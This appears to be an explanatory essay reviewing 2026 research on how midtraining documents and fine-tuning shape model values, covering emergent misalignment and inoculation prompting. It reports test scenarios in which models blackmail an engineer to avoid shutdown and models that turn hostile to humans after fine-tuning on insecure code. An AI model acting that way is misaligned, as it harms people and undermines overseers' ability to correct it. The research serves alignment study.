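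Baines and colleagues also invented Python 4, a dialect of Python with unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They midtrained models on documents about the dialect, then trained them on programs that used four of its unusual rules. After this second stage, the models used four other rules from the documents less often than before. The rate fell from 75 to 50 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 48 to 9 per cent in the smallest model.

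The models may have copied the practice programs, which never used those four rules. But a learner looking for a reason could have done the same, because a rule's absence from the examples is also evidence. If a programmer writes a thousand programs without once using a feature, it is fair to infer that the programmer avoids it. So neither this result nor the weak transfer of the Charter's two rules clearly favours similarity.

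Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of midtraining too. Baines and colleagues report that, in a version of Gemma 4, midtraining on Charter documents raised Charter-following by 34 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning on the same task. Those figures are for models that answered without reasoning first. When the model did reason first, it often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting its phrases word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

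A better test of inferred reasons would use documents that explain the Charter's purpose, which is to share work fairly, but don't mention crews that have lost work through illness. A model that had inferred the purpose should favour such a crew when the written rules leave a tie, whereas one that extends the examples by similarity would have no example of this to copy.

Most of the results come from a single training run per condition, and the invented world is much simpler than real moral choices. The researchers also note that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used.

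### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines and colleagues describe and partly repeat an earlier study by Chloe Li and others, which had more encouraging results. Li and others found that midtraining a model on an explanation of its values could shape what it later learned from fine-tuning. One model's midtraining documents linked a liking for cream cheese to America, and another's linked it to affordability. Both models were then fine-tuned on the same examples, which expressed only the liking for cream cheese. If the models used the documents to interpret the examples, fine-tuning should make the first more patriotic and the second more concerned with low prices.

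The difficulty is that documents about America might make a model more patriotic by themselves. Baines and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether documents and examples do more together than the sum of their separate effects. If T is the strength of the trait, the measure is

$$T(\text{both})-T(\text{examples only})-T(\text{documents only})+T(\text{neither})$$

Suppose a model scores 0.30 for patriotism with neither the documents nor the examples, 0.40 with the documents alone, 0.32 with the examples alone and 0.58 with both. The measure is 0.58 − 0.32 − 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.16. A positive result suggests that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples.

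Across six models and both traits, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Which trait showed the effect also varied by model. A Llama model scored 0.16 for America and slightly below zero for affordability, while a Mistral model scored 0.20 for affordability and almost zero for America. Three models trained on the America documents became more patriotic without the cheese examples than with them.

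This is the most direct test of the inferred-reason account so far, because the examples stay the same and only the stated reason changes. The results weakly support the account. Some models seem to use a reason to interpret examples, but nobody can yet predict which models will do so, or for which reasons.

### Actions with and without reasons

Anthropic found stronger effects in its own Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios that give a model the chance to further its goal by acting unethically. In one, an engineer plans to shut the model down, and the model has information about his affair that it could use to blackmail him.

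The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. In these answers, the assistant still resisted but more often explained its decision in terms of its values. The best version of this training reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent.

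Another data set resembled the test even less. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted. Three million tokens of this advice gave the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, misconduct was 19 times as frequent.

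These results are hard to explain by similarity between situations, which would have favoured the 10,000 temptation scenarios. Another kind of similarity might still explain them, since a model that has seen many careful ethical arguments may learn to produce one whenever it sees a dilemma, and the argument may then lead it to the right action. To find out whether the particular reasons matter, researchers could train one model to refuse blackmail because it is wrong and another to refuse because it would probably get caught. If the models learned the reasons, the second should be more willing to blackmail someone when nobody could find out.

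Kutasov and colleagues also tried midtraining on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Midtraining probably worked better here than in the dispatcher experiments partly because their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while the dispatcher's rewards fit both motives.

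Baines and colleagues found a similar but limited benefit when they repeated another of Chloe Li's experiments. A Qwen model trained on documents explaining its intended values misbehaved in 6 per cent of tests when none of its fine-tuning examples contradicted those values. When 2 per cent of the examples did, it misbehaved in 31 per cent of tests, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained without the documents. When 20 per cent did, the model trained with the documents misbehaved in 67 per cent of tests, about the same as before any training in these values.

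### When the stories made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports mostly negative results. Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, and another copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

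On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on examples of good AIs did best and the copy trained on examples of bad AIs did worst, as expected. On more realistic conversations, the differences were inconsistent. The copy trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test, but the copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the copy trained without such documents. When the models worked as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

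The similarity account predicts an effect that fades with distance from the training documents. But it doesn't explain why stories about bad AIs sometimes improved behaviour. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may have made questions of good conduct more noticeable to the model, making good behaviour easier to learn. Alternatively, the model may have treated the stories as facts about other AIs, with no bearing on how it should act.

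A model may have to identify with a character before it adopts the character's values. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model stories that differ only in the AI character's name, using the model's own name in one set and an unrelated system's name in the other. If the model does have to identify with the character, the name should matter. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence that it does. In a test scenario, Claude behaved worse when it played an AI with a different name.

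### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and found that the models began to express hostility to humans and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples.

One explanation is that the model acts as if it had inferred that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would be more likely than a careful one to give users insecure code without warning them. "This assistant is malicious" is also a simpler hypothesis than "this assistant is malicious when it writes code and kind otherwise". Researchers who favour this account have found patterns in models' activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, that seem to correspond to malicious personas. Strengthening or weakening these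 patterns changes how badly the models behave.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, that the bad behaviour spreads by similarity. They collected 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and that a model could answer harmfully. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations for each question and measured how far they were from the average activation for the harmful training prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model and had another model score how harmful its answers were.

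After the harmful fine-tuning, models tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Before the fine-tuning it was −0.07. The harmfulness scores were averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so distance is probably a weaker guide to any single answer. In every data set except insecure code, one of the four, open-ended questions also tended to be closer to the training prompts, which may account for part of the effect.

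The format of the examples mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. For example, instead of saying that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos, the assistant writes a function that returns that statement. Presenting the same content as code rather than advice lowered the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

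Li and colleagues take this as evidence for similarity, since most test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. But the format could also affect what a model infers about character. Someone who tells a patient to ignore a dangerous symptom seems malicious or reckless, while someone who writes a function that returns the same advice may just be doing what the user asked.

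Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. The instructed models gave harmful answers too, but distance from the training data did not consistently predict which answers were harmful. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. They are probably right about a general switch, but the fine-tuned models could still be making a more limited inference. Someone who has seen only an adviser's bad medical advice might reasonably suspect that the adviser gives dangerous health advice in general, be less sure about the adviser's financial advice, and have no opinion about the adviser's views on poetry. Their suspicion would also weaken with distance from medicine.

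Other results suggest that if these models learned bad characters at all, they learned several different ones. If they had all learned the same character, the difference in activations between harmful and harmless answers should point in roughly the same direction whatever the training data. The directions were similar for models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but almost unrelated for models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice increased its share of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

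The similarity account also has trouble explaining some results. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question hardly changes its meaning, but it could greatly change how harmful the answer was, and distance from the training data did not predict these changes. A more complicated measure, fitted to the harmful model's behaviour on other questions, predicted them better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. The character account doesn't explain the effect of the random tokens either, since a malicious adviser would have no reason to care about them.

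To test which account is right, researchers could midtrain two copies of a model on different documents, one set attributing bad medical answers to malice and the other to ignorance, and then fine-tune both copies on the same bad medical answers. They could then ask each copy what it would do with power over other people, along with other questions equally far from the medical data. The copies should answer alike if the similarity account is right, but only the copy that read about malice should become hostile if the character account is right. The researchers would have to measure the distances between the questions and the medical data again after midtraining, because the documents might change them.

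### What the model already contained

Bad behaviour also depends on how well a model learns its harmful task and on what the model was like beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower error on the harmful examples usually behaved worse elsewhere. They tried several schedules for changing the size of the training steps, hoping that one would teach the task without the bad behaviour spreading, but none did much better at the same level of error. An earlier study they cite found that models learn broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment, as one would expect if a general bad trait is simpler than one with exceptions.

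Activations from before the harmful fine-tuning also predicted between about 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in harmfulness across questions. Zhang and colleagues add in their conference slides that when training and test prompts had more overlapping activations, fine-tuning tended to change the two more similarly. These findings support the view that harm spreads along similarities the model already represents, but those similarities might include what the model has learned about kinds of people.

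*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the model's pretraining directly, using artificial tasks that each had an ordinary and a "misaligned" version. On a hard task, it found that the effects of harmful fine-tuning spread further when pretraining had included more of the misaligned version. Relative to the effect on the task itself, the spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The extra misaligned pretraining may have raised the model's prior on misaligned behaviour, but it may also just have given the model more practice at it.

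One of Zhang and colleagues' results fits neither account well. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated answer to each question. The low-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the high-rated ones caused some. Good chemistry answers give a model little reason to infer a bad character and little harm to generalize from. Perhaps fine-tuning on almost anything can erase some of a model's safety training. Experiments on emergent misalignment therefore need a comparison with harmless data in the same style. Without one, researchers may mistake the loss of safety training for the spread of a harmful value.

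### Explaining the bad examples away

If models infer a bad character from bad examples, then an innocent explanation for the examples should weaken the inference. Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose one assistant in 100 is malicious, and malicious assistants write insecure code 90 per cent of the time, while ordinary ones write it 5 per cent of the time. After two pieces of insecure code, the probability that the assistant is malicious is about 77 per cent. But if a teacher had asked for insecure code to show a class, an ordinary assistant would write it as often as a malicious one, so the probability would stay at 1 per cent.

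Betley and colleagues had found that training on insecure code caused less misalignment when the user requested the code for educational purposes. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general method. The model is trained with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then tested without that instruction. In a simple case, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when tested without it.

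The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the broad misalignment that training on three data sets otherwise caused. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

One of those data sets contained only unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as the fondness for out-of-tune recorders. Fine-tuning on these tastes made models misaligned, while fine-tuning on popular tastes did not. The unusual tastes are harmless, so a model cannot become hostile by extending them. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats them as signs of bad intent, and that the instruction provides another explanation for them. The result is some of the better evidence for the character account, though it is odd that unusual tastes would suggest malice.

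The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in code prevented most of the misalignment, but a very similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. In another experiment, researchers first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish and someone called Alice writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was weaker than an explicit instruction to use capitals, so the effect is not reliable.

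The method may also work for reasons other than explaining away. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gives no innocent reason for insecure code, but it may teach the model to misbehave only when an instruction like that is present. In support of this, Tan and colleagues found that some later instructions, including one about the security of the code, could still bring out broad misalignment in models that otherwise behaved well.

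Tan and colleagues also propose that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training has less to change. A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports this with its finding that instructions work better when they draw out more of the bad trait before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in its tests on emergent misalignment, inoculation instructions often failed to draw out the bad behaviour before training, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" drew out more of it.

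Surprise and explanation are hard to separate because a good explanation of an example also makes it less surprising. Researchers could compare models trained on insecure code under two instructions that make the code equally likely before training. One instruction would say that a teacher needs flawed code for a class, and the other that the assistant is malicious. If only surprise matters, both instructions should equally limit how far the training spreads to other behavior. If the stated reason also matters, later hints of malice should bring out hostility in the model trained with the malicious instruction and have much less effect on the model trained with the teacher instruction.
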